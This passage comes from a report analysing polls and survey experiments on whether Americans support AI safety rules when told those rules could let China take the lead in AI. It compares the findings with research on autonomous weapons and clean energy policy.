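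Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a safety preference 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that ordinary voters' answers may be a poor guide to how lawmakers would answer.

### Jobs and bans on AI

An economic benefit can make people less willing to restrict AI, even when they also consider its harms. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) showed 932 people in five countries pairs of algorithms and asked which one the government should prohibit. The algorithms differed in features such as how they affected jobs, how they treated private data and whether they discriminated. The table shows, in percentage points, how each feature changed the chance that people chose an algorithm for prohibition.

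| Feature | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Violates privacy | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The Indian figure for unemployment refers to a "somewhat high" risk. The effects of privacy in Chile and of discrimination in China and India could easily be due to chance, and the evidence on job creation in India and privacy in China is weak.

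Respondents in all five countries were less likely to prohibit an algorithm if it created jobs. This gives some support to the idea behind the competitiveness argument, that people care about what their country would lose from a restriction. But Ehret also estimated responses to an algorithm that created jobs and put few people out of work, but discriminated, shared private data without consent and was impossible to understand. Respondents were no less likely than average to prohibit it, and Germans were more likely to. This fits the Singapore experiment on driverless vehicles, where good news about jobs didn't cancel out a warning about danger.

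It is hard to say how far this applies to American safety rules, because the sample included no Americans and averaged fewer than 200 people per country. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, even if they wanted to prohibit neither, and they took the new jobs as given.

### When people hear about AI's benefits

Making a technology look better is another way to reduce support for rules on it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). Some participants read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither text. Participants answered on a scale from −100 to +100.

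| Outcome | Control average | Effect of benefit message | Effect of harm message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

In their abstract, the researchers write that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is thin. The estimated effect of −4.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +1 and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even under a one-sided test (p = 0.069). The benefit message had a somewhat larger effect when the text credited it to a news article instead of a scientist, reducing support by 6.0 points (one-sided p = 0.034). Good news about AI can probably reduce support for regulating it, but the effect is small and may not appear every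 time.

The same message increased support for subsidies by 15.4 points, nearly four times as much as it reduced support for regulation. Some of that gap must come from the subject, because both the message and the subsidy were about energy use in buildings. Still, the gap shows that support for spending can be a misleading guide to support for safety rules. Even after the good news, people supported stricter rules by a wide margin.

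Another experiment, with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024, found no such decrease. One group read a mock news article about how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and another read one about its risks in the same areas. The positive article made people more optimistic about AI and more supportive of developing it, but it didn't make them think federal regulation was less important. The negative article raised the importance people gave to regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale.

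The researchers in that survey also asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is similar to a testing requirement. The negative article increased agreement by 0.31, and the positive one had no significant effect. The three groups may not have been fully comparable, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read.

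If AI saves energy, there is less need for environmental rules. The argument that China will take the lead adds a drawback to safety rules but leaves the danger just as large. People who are worried about AI might resist the China argument more strongly than a message about benefits because it gives them no reason to feel safer. Or they might find it more persuasive because they can accept it and still be worried. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

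### An experiment that would answer the question

None of the experiments above varied an argument about China and then measured support for a particular AI safety rule. A fairly ordinary survey experiment could do this, with four groups:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Control | An article on an unrelated subject |
| Race | The United States and China are competing for leadership in AI |
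| Delay | A testing rule would delay new American AI models by several months |
| China argument | A testing rule would delay new American AI models by several months, and China would use that time to get ahead |

Afterwards, everyone would rate on a seven-point scale how much they support or oppose the same rule, which would require companies to let outside experts test their most powerful AI models before release. Neither the question nor the survey's introduction should mention China. Otherwise the control group would hear part of the argument too, as it did in the arms-race experiment. It would also be better not to name an agency, because some people would judge the agency rather than the rule.

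Comparing the China argument with the control group would show its total effect. People might dislike a delay for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as having to wait for better medical tools, so comparing the China argument with the delay text would show how much China adds to an ordinary complaint about slow regulation. The race text would show whether a reminder of the competition is enough to lower support, without a claim that the rule affects it.

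After the question about the rule, the survey could ask about slowing development, spending on AI research and approval of AI in general. It should also ask whether people expect the rule to weaken the country's position and how much they care about that. The answers would help show whether the argument changed people's beliefs or their priorities, but not conclusively, because people also adjust such answers to match the opinion they have just given.

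The China argument may work differently on people who think the United States is already behind. To test this, researchers could ask people which country they think is ahead in a separate survey a few weeks before the experiment, among questions on other subjects, so that the question doesn't remind them of the race during the experiment.

The experiment would have to be large. For 80% power with a two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

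*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the benefit message reduced support for regulation by about 0.08 standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people per group, or 6,300 in all. For an effect of 0.05, the total would be around 25,000.

If the China argument did reduce support, the comparison with the delay text would matter most for the debate over actual bills. If both texts reduced support by the same amount, mentioning China would add nothing to the effect of mentioning a delay, and the argument over a testing rule would be about how many months the tests take.

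## Why do polls on safety versus staying ahead of China give different answers?

No experiment has tested the China argument against a particular AI safety rule, so both sides of the debate quote polls that seem to contradict one another. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% said it should, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that a Politico poll in September 2026 found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

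The pollsters asked about different things, and opinion probably didn't change that much in a year. In the same month as the Politico poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Several other polls have offered a similar choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes one by the polling firm Change Research. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) covers a survey from June. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on polling by a firm called Inquire in two states with close Senate races, shortly before the midterm elections. The table gives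 each choice as the pollster or a news outlet described it.

| Poll | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | US adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing the rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
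| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if the lead in AI may go to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% to 9% |
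| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI | Split |
| Inquire, October 2026 | 501 likely voters in Iowa, 504 in Ohio | Pass reasonable safety measures even if the US is not always first in the AI race, or put innovation first with fewer rules | Iowa 67% to 24%, Ohio 67% to 26% |

### What people have to give up

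Support for AI rules was higher in a poll that mentioned a tradeoff than in one that didn't, the opposite of what one would expect. When Gallup's question mentioned a tradeoff, 80% supported rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less when the question mentioned no tradeoff.

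The word "maintain" probably explains the difference. Gallup's respondents chose between keeping the rules they supposed already existed and reducing them, while Navigator's respondents counted as supporters only if they wanted more rules than the country has now. Someone content with the current rules would therefore be a supporter in Gallup's poll but not in Navigator's. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so its 80% is weak evidence of public support for a new testing requirement.

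Support for safety also varies with the drawback pollsters describe. Gallup and Quinnipiac described slower development, and 80% and 86%, respectively, made the safe choice. Inquire described not always being first, and 67% did. When the same Inquire voters rated safety measures one at a time, 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio supported government safety testing before release, which is 18 to 20 points higher than when they had to weigh safety measures against being first. Some of that gap must come from the change of format, because it is easier to approve of a proposal than to prefer it to something else. Inquire's trade-off was also fairly gentle, with "reasonable" measures on one side and "not always first" on the other.

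A 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute put the rivalry in stronger terms. TIME reported that 50% of voters wanted the United States to impose safety limits and tough tests, and to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The safety option was an odd way to measure support for domestic rules, since it assumed that the United States was ahead and could stop everyone else.

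The Fox News poll named China and still found about 80% on the side of caution, but its question presented China as a reason for going fast. Voters could choose the careful approach without accepting that China would take the lead, and they could reasonably think America would stay ahead anyway. The Change Research question attached the possible loss of the lead to the safe choice itself, which is a harder test and closer to what opponents of a bill say. Even so, Swartz reports a majority for stricter rules.

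Fox's pollsters also come closest to comparing a question that mentions China with one that doesn't. In May 2026 they asked whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters chose the public interest by 80% to 19%, nearly the same as the December result. This is only weak evidence that mentioning China made no difference, because the rest of the question had also changed, five months had passed, and two samples of 1,000 could easily miss a three-point effect.

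The totals may also hide opposite shifts among younger and older voters. When the question was about innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. When it was about staying ahead of China, the younger group was more cautious. This would make sense if young people like innovation and older people worry about China. Pew Research Center did find that older Americans care more about the lead, with 56% of those aged 65 and over saying it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. But each Fox poll included perhaps 150 or 200 young voters, so this reading of the results is no more than a good guess.

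### A rule or a halt

Much of the apparent conflict between the Gallup and Politico polls arises because Gallup asked about rules and Politico asked about slowing down. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). That is far below the 86% who told Quinnipiac they supported safety standards that might slow development. Someone who wants AI companies to pass a safety test and then continue development would support the standards but reject the pause.

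Even support for a halt depends on which other answers a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen slowing down if given Quinnipiac's options.

The AI Policy Institute found a much larger difference within a single survey. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between a ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban, while 66% chose the standards. Support for a ban depended on the alternative offered, so either result reported alone could mislead readers about whether Americans want to stop AI.

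The institute repeated this with data centers and kept the wording of the ban the same. About 57% preferred to ban local data centers when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safety requirements, worker retraining and other protections.

A question about China that offers only a halt or a race leaves out the policy most people prefer, which is rules without a halt. People who hold that view must choose between two things they don't want, and a reminder of a halt's drawbacks may be enough to decide their answer. The polling company Public First found a similar division a year earlier. Its slides, *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), describe Americans as torn over whether slowing AI would be worthwhile if it let China take the lead, but also report broad support "in the abstract" for a wide range of AI policies.

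### One survey, eight wordings

In a single survey in June, the AI Policy Institute asked the same sample about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question.

| Question | For oversight | Alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
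| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The first five questions made people choose between two approaches, and the last three asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

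When voters choose between policies, the result depends heavily on how extreme the alternative is. Only 8% chose "no regulation". That option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the standards option was presented as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, so a close result would have been surprising. Voluntary review and company-led standards, which a company might actually propose instead of a law, drew 22% and 24%. The 62% and 65% are therefore better guides to a real legislative fight than the 78%.

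Support for formal review was almost the same when the question offered a light-touch alternative (68%) as when it asked about formal review alone (65%). The comparison with new drugs may have raised support slightly and the alternative may have lowered it slightly, or neither may have had any effect.

Describing a test in terms of national security didn't make it more popular with either party. Mandatory safety testing had 71% support, compared with 59% for national-security testing. Support for safety testing was 72% in both parties, but support for national-security testing was 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Perhaps Democrats distrust the federal agencies that would do national-security testing under a Republican president.

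Chance can't explain the largest gaps. The survey's margin of error is 4.2 points, but the institute used split samples for some comparisons, showing different wordings to different people. If two wordings each went to half the sample, each would have a margin of about 4.2 × √2 ≈ 5.9 points, and the difference between them would have a margin of about 5.9 × √2 ≈ 8.4 points. The 19-point range is well outside that margin, and the 12-point gap between the two kinds of testing is also outside it, but the three-point gap between 65% and 68% could be chance.

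The eight questions also propose different policies, so wording can't explain the whole range of results. Voters may like government-led standards less than a safety test. The AI Policy Institute's claim that it paired each option with its strongest objection is also open to dispute. Its examples of the risks and costs named in the questions include bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and slower innovation, but not losing to China, which many opponents would call their strongest objection. The institute acknowledges on its web page for the survey that the size of the majority depends on the question.

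### Asking again after raising China

One poll tried to measure how the China argument affects opinion. In 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it. It asked them again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

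| Preference | First answer | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| The fastest possible development | 19% | 33% |
| Neither | 15% | 17% |

The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. At least 16% of the sample must have stopped preferring limits, and the undecided share barely changed. This poll is the best evidence here that the argument can change opinion.

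The before-and-after comparison may well overstate the effect of hearing about a threat, because there was no control group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. People who hear about a threat between two identical questions can also easily guess which way their second answer is supposed to move.

Suppose a control group had answered twice, with questions about an unrelated subject in between, and its support for the fastest development had risen from 19% to 24%. The effect of raising China would then be 14 − 5 = 9 points. The true correction could be larger or smaller, and it could even put the effect above 14 points if people were reluctant to contradict their first answers.

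On the poll's other questions about China, 74% said they didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI, and 43% agreed that the party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. If people answered these before the repeated question, they had spent several minutes thinking about Chinese misconduct without considering the case for rules. Surveys that brief respondents on both sides' arguments come closer to a real debate.

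Many more Americans have heard the China argument since then, so it might shift opinion less if the poll were repeated today. The question was also about limits on rapid development, which is closer to measuring willingness to slow down than support for a testing rule. Still, conditions were close to ideal for the argument, and people continued to prefer limits by 50% to 33%.

### Wanting both the lead and the rules

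Most Americans care about the AI race with China, so indifference to it doesn't explain why they choose safety in polls. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale, and 37% gave it a 10. Also, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more.

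These figures also depend on wording. Pew found that 43% of respondents thought American leadership was extremely or very important, which seems much lower than RAND's 72%. But another 34% thought it was somewhat important, and the total of 77% is close to the 79% who told Gallup it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can therefore make public concern about the race look high or low by choosing which figure to quote.

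Gallup asked about both the lead and the rules, so one can work out how many people must want both. If 80% would keep the rules even at the cost of speed and 79% think it important to be ahead, the overlap is at least

80 + 79 − 100 = 59%

At least 59% of American adults therefore hold both views. The real share is probably higher, because 59% is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups. In March 2025, Change Research also found that a majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development, and that a majority wanted stricter rules at home even if those rules made American companies less competitive.

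Safety tends to come out ahead when people rate the importance of each goal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But people rated each goal separately and could give both the highest rating, so the results don't show how much of one they would give up for the other.

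Many people want both safety and a lead over China, so their answer to a trade-off question depends on how much of one they think they would lose by choosing the other. They might accept a few months' delay for testing but not permanent Chinese leadership. That could explain why support for the safe choice tends to fall as the stated consequence gets closer to losing to China, even if no one's views on safety change.

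### Where the parties differ

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers about safety rules but rather different ones about speed and the race with China. The table also includes *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which summarizes the AP-NORC survey that produced the figures on human control.

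| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
| Protect the public rather than promote innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% |
| Prioritize safety over innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
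| Pause AI development (Politico, Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | 34% | 54% |

The parties are five to nine points apart on the first four questions and 14 to 22 points apart on the other three. A message about China therefore addresses something Republicans already care about more, so it would probably work better on them.

The Iowa and Ohio poll fits that expectation. Republicans chose safety measures over fewer rules by only 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. Support for the safe choice was 13 points lower than in Gallup's poll among all respondents, and 23 to 29 points lower among Republicans. Mentioning the AI race doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two polls were a year apart and covered different populations.

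The Iowa result is also less certain than it looks. If about 225 of the 501 voters were Republicans, the standard error of the 11-point lead is

√((0.50 + 0.39 − 0.11²) / 225) ≈ 0.062

The lead then has a margin of error of about 12 points, so Iowa's Republicans might have been evenly divided. Averaging the two states gives a lead of 14 or 15 points with a margin of error of about 9, which is fairly good evidence that Republicans in these states leaned toward safety measures.

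Other polls found similar results. In a poll by the research firm Logit Group and Hudson Pacific, 78% of Americans favored stronger oversight even at the expense of innovation or global competitiveness. Logit Group also reported that 64% of Republicans favored more regulation in the face of competition from China. In 2025, Change Research found majority support in every party when regulation was weighed against companies' competitiveness. For 2026, when regulation was weighed against the lead over China, Swartz says only that more Republicans favored it than opposed it.

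The division over speed may be recent. In the first round of the America's New Majority Project poll, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats wanted to limit rapid development. Public First's slides from 2025 describe Trump voters as more likely to support slowing AI research. By September 2026 they were less likely than Harris voters to want a pause, and 40% of them said the country should continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, compared with 28% of Harris voters. By then Trump had argued against a slowdown, saying it would benefit China. Some of his voters may have followed him, though these polls can't establish that because they asked different people different questions.

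### Who pays for the polls

Many of these pollsters or their sponsors have an interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, as TIME noted. The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of creative organizations, and AI threatens the jobs of many of the people the coalition represents. It commissioned a survey that found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology, according to *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Inquire is run by a Republican pollster. In its memo on Iowa and Ohio, it advises candidates to champion safety measures but doesn't disclose who paid for the poll.

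On the other side, America's New Majority Project published its results with a section on how to use them, where it notes that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions on AI development". Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in technology.

Poll results are easier to trust when they don't suit the sponsor, though results that do aren't necessarily wrong. An organization devoted to American competitiveness had little to gain from finding that 80% would accept slower development to keep safety rules. The conservative project that wanted to show the power of the China argument also reported that half of the public still preferred limits. Fox News polls, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conduct together, produced results close to those of the safety advocates.

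Poll sponsors have more influence over which options people see than over how they answer. The AI Policy Institute's most quoted result comes from asking people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, though few companies openly ask for no regulation. An opponent of rules could get a much closer result with an equally honest poll by asking about a pause that lets China take the lead, though few safety bills would impose such a pause.

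## What has the same argument done for other technologies?

Researchers have directly tested how foreign competition affects public opinion on autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire on targets without human control. Americans who hear that other countries are developing these weapons become more willing to have the United States build them too, but apparently no less willing to limit them by international agreement. In clean energy, politicians cite foreign competition as a reason for government action, but experiments have found that similar arguments do little to raise support.

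### Weapons that a rival is building

Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban autonomous weapons, argues that they would break international law. It bases part of this argument on the Martens Clause, under which states should consider the "dictates of the public conscience". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that most opposed the weapons. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then ran an experiment to see how firm that opposition was, and published the results in *Research & Politics* in 2016.

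In Horowitz's control group, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other participants read about circumstances in which the weapons might be useful, such as when they protected American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016) reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a talk described in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away when adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

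Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), that every condition in the experiment favored the weapons. No participant read about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that Carpenter had already shown people were opposed, so the useful test was whether anything could reduce their opposition. That is a fair reason for the design, but it means the experiment measured the effect of an argument presented without a counterargument.

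Two polls show how large the shift can look. In August 2018, the think tank Brookings asked 2,000 adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, and then whether it should be if adversaries were already doing so. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a similar pair of questions that Gallup asked in 2025. The table compares both polls with the America's New Majority Project poll on rapid AI development.

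| Poll | For and against at first | For and against after mention of rivals | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, AI for warfare | 30% to 39% | 45% to 25% | 29 points |
| Gallup, AI weapons | 39% to 48% | 53% to 32% | 30 points |
| America's New Majority Project, fastest AI development | 19% to 66% | 33% to 50% | 30 points |

The three shifts are almost identical, although the questions were about different things. This may be a coincidence, or it may come from asking people twice without a control group.

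The starting points differed. Opinion on weapons was fairly close, so the shift turned a minority into a majority, while limits on AI development had a large enough lead to stay ahead. Mandatory safety testing led by 71% to 13% in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, and would still lead by 28 points if that margin shrank by 30.

Neither weapons poll named China, despite the Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Brookings asked about "adversaries" and Gallup about other nations. In the Gallup poll, about a third of Americans still opposed the weapons even if other countries built them first, so moral qualms don't simply go away. But strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%, so the change went beyond a few undecided people leaning toward support.

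### Building a weapon and limiting it

A randomized experiment gives better evidence that news about other countries raises support. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans. People became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that either rivals or allies were already developing them.

The result for allies is surprising if fear is the whole explanation, because nobody needs a weapon to defend against an ally. News that an ally is developing a weapon may make it seem normal or inevitable, and news about a rival could work partly in the same way.

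Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. So people who become more willing to build a weapon don't necessarily become less willing to restrict it. The same distinction applied to self-driving cars, where whether to allow testing is a separate question from what rules testing should follow.

A survey that gave people arguments on both sides found something similar. It asked 1,202 adults about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. One argument against the treaty was that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60% and 64% found each opposing argument convincing, but 74% favored the treaty in the end, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating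 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The share who found the argument about enemies convincing and still favored the treaty must be at least

60 + 74 − 100 = 34%

Support had been seven points higher in 2024, at 81%. The 2025 survey had a margin of error of three points, and if the earlier one was about as precise, the margin for the difference is about four points. The fall is therefore probably real, but the survey doesn't establish whether worries about rivals caused it.

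These results may make the prospects for domestic AI rules look better than they are. A treaty also applies to rivals, at least on paper, which addresses much of the objection that they will get ahead. A testing requirement would cover only American companies, so someone who supports a treaty because China would have to sign it might still oppose the requirement.

Mentioning enemies in a poll question can also seem to raise support more than it does. In a poll by the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. When another question offered a choice of policies, 21% wanted to develop and deploy the weapons and 49% wanted to research them without deploying them. About 70% therefore accepted research on that question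 too, so the mention of enemies may have added almost nothing.

It may not matter much which enemy people have in mind. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent made no significant difference to support for using the weapons, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did. The experiment was about using weapons in a conflict, though, and the effect of an argument about who will lead in AI might depend more on which country is the rival.

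### Military AI in nine countries

Outside experiments, people's views of military AI depend less on particular rivals than one might expect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7, from analyzing satellite images to using a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

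That last use was the least popular in every country, averaging 3.89 in the United Kingdom, just below the middle of the scale. People were more accepting of the other uses, especially those that didn't involve killing. The table shows how much support for the six uses changed with each extra point on a measure of people's other attitudes, after adjusting for the other measures.

| Attitude | Change in support |
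|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers hadn't expected. This may be because people who consider AI dangerous also expect other countries to use it, and don't want their own military to be without it. Or some people may think AI is powerful in every respect, and so rate both its benefits and its risks highly. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

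Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries. If rivalry with China were a major reason for that support, one would expect people who distrust China to be more supportive. People who distrusted Russia more were more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the link was weak. Each extra point of distrust went with about 0.05 more support, so the difference between the two ends of the scale would be only about 0.3.

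The survey result is compatible with the experiments. Distrusting a country is different from learning that it is building a particular weapon, and an experiment can make that news more prominent than it is in everyday life. The researchers also adjusted for people's attitudes to military force, which may account for some of the effect of distrust. But the survey suggests that even in Taiwan, people don't always think about China when they consider military AI.

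### Why a weapon may matter more than a lead

A rival's weapon would probably change more minds than a rival's commercial lead. If another country already has autonomous weapons, refusing to build them doesn't remove the danger, so restraint is much less appealing. A safety test for American AI models still has its main benefit whatever China does, which is to protect Americans from faulty American models.

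The argument about weapons is also shorter: an enemy has the weapon, so we need one to defend ourselves. To accept that a testing rule is dangerous, a voter has to believe that it will delay American models, that China will use the delay to take the lead, and that this lead will harm Americans. A voter who thinks each step is 70% likely given the ones before it should think all three together are only about 34% likely (0.7³).

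Self-defense is also a reason many people already support autonomous weapons. When Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, the vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces. Few mentioned protecting civilians. News about a rival's weapons strengthens this existing reason.

Nobody has tested the difference directly, and the nearly equal shifts in the polls give no sign of it. The line between a commercial and a military lead is also getting harder to draw. Jungherr and colleagues mention reports that the United States used AI to select targets in air strikes on Iran in 2026. A politician who says a safety rule will help China can therefore be talking about weapons, and many listeners will probably take it that way.

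### Clean energy as a national industry

Foreign competition can also be an argument for government action. In November 2023, Republican senator Bill Cassidy proposed a fee, in effect aimed at China, on imports made with high greenhouse gas emissions. The Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law passed under President Biden, offered tax credits for electric vehicles made in North America. Supporters of such policies hope that jobs or less dependence on other countries will appeal to voters who care little about the climate.

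Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested part of this idea in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). In two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total, each participant read one justification for climate policy. Some read the usual one, that it reduces the risks of climate change. Others read that it would bring economic benefits through innovation and green jobs, strengthen communities or improve health. The researchers then measured participants' support for climate policies and willingness to act themselves.

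The alternative justifications made no significant difference, either overall or among people who doubted that climate change was serious. Climate Home News reported that the comparison was with arguments based purely on climate risk. The result therefore shows that the economic argument did no better than the usual one, and doesn't show that it had no effect at all. It also doesn't rule out a small advantage. Even if the researchers had combined both experiments and divided everyone equally among the four justifications, each group would have had about 416 people. The smallest effect they could then have detected with 80% power is

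2.8 × √(2 / 416) ≈ 0.19 standard deviations

This is about twice the effect that the message about AI's benefits had on support for regulation in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment.

Bernauer and McGrath's own explanation is that Americans had already heard many claims about climate policy from all sides, a problem known as pretreatment. They recommended experiments that test frames against counter-frames, as Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen did for clean energy.

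None of the texts was about a foreign rival, so they tested only half of the competitiveness argument. *Green Protectionism in the Eyes of the Beholder*, a 2024 working paper by RyuGyung Park, a doctoral student at the University of California, Davis, came closer to testing all of it. Park analyzed answers from about 2,060 Americans who read about a $5,000 tax credit for electric vehicles. The control group read only about the credit. Everyone else read that at least 45% of a vehicle's components had to be made in the United States.

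Some participants also read that this requirement would create well-paid jobs, and others that foreign suppliers could threaten to cut off critical components such as batteries. Two more groups each read one of these arguments and were also told that all Democrats in Congress had voted for the bill and all Republicans against it. The table shows the effects among participants who were not told about the vote, in points on the survey's answer scales.

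| What people read | Support for the subsidy | Belief that it helps the economy | Belief that it helps security |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-made requirement | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Requirement and jobs argument | +0.02 | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| Requirement and security argument | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.22 |

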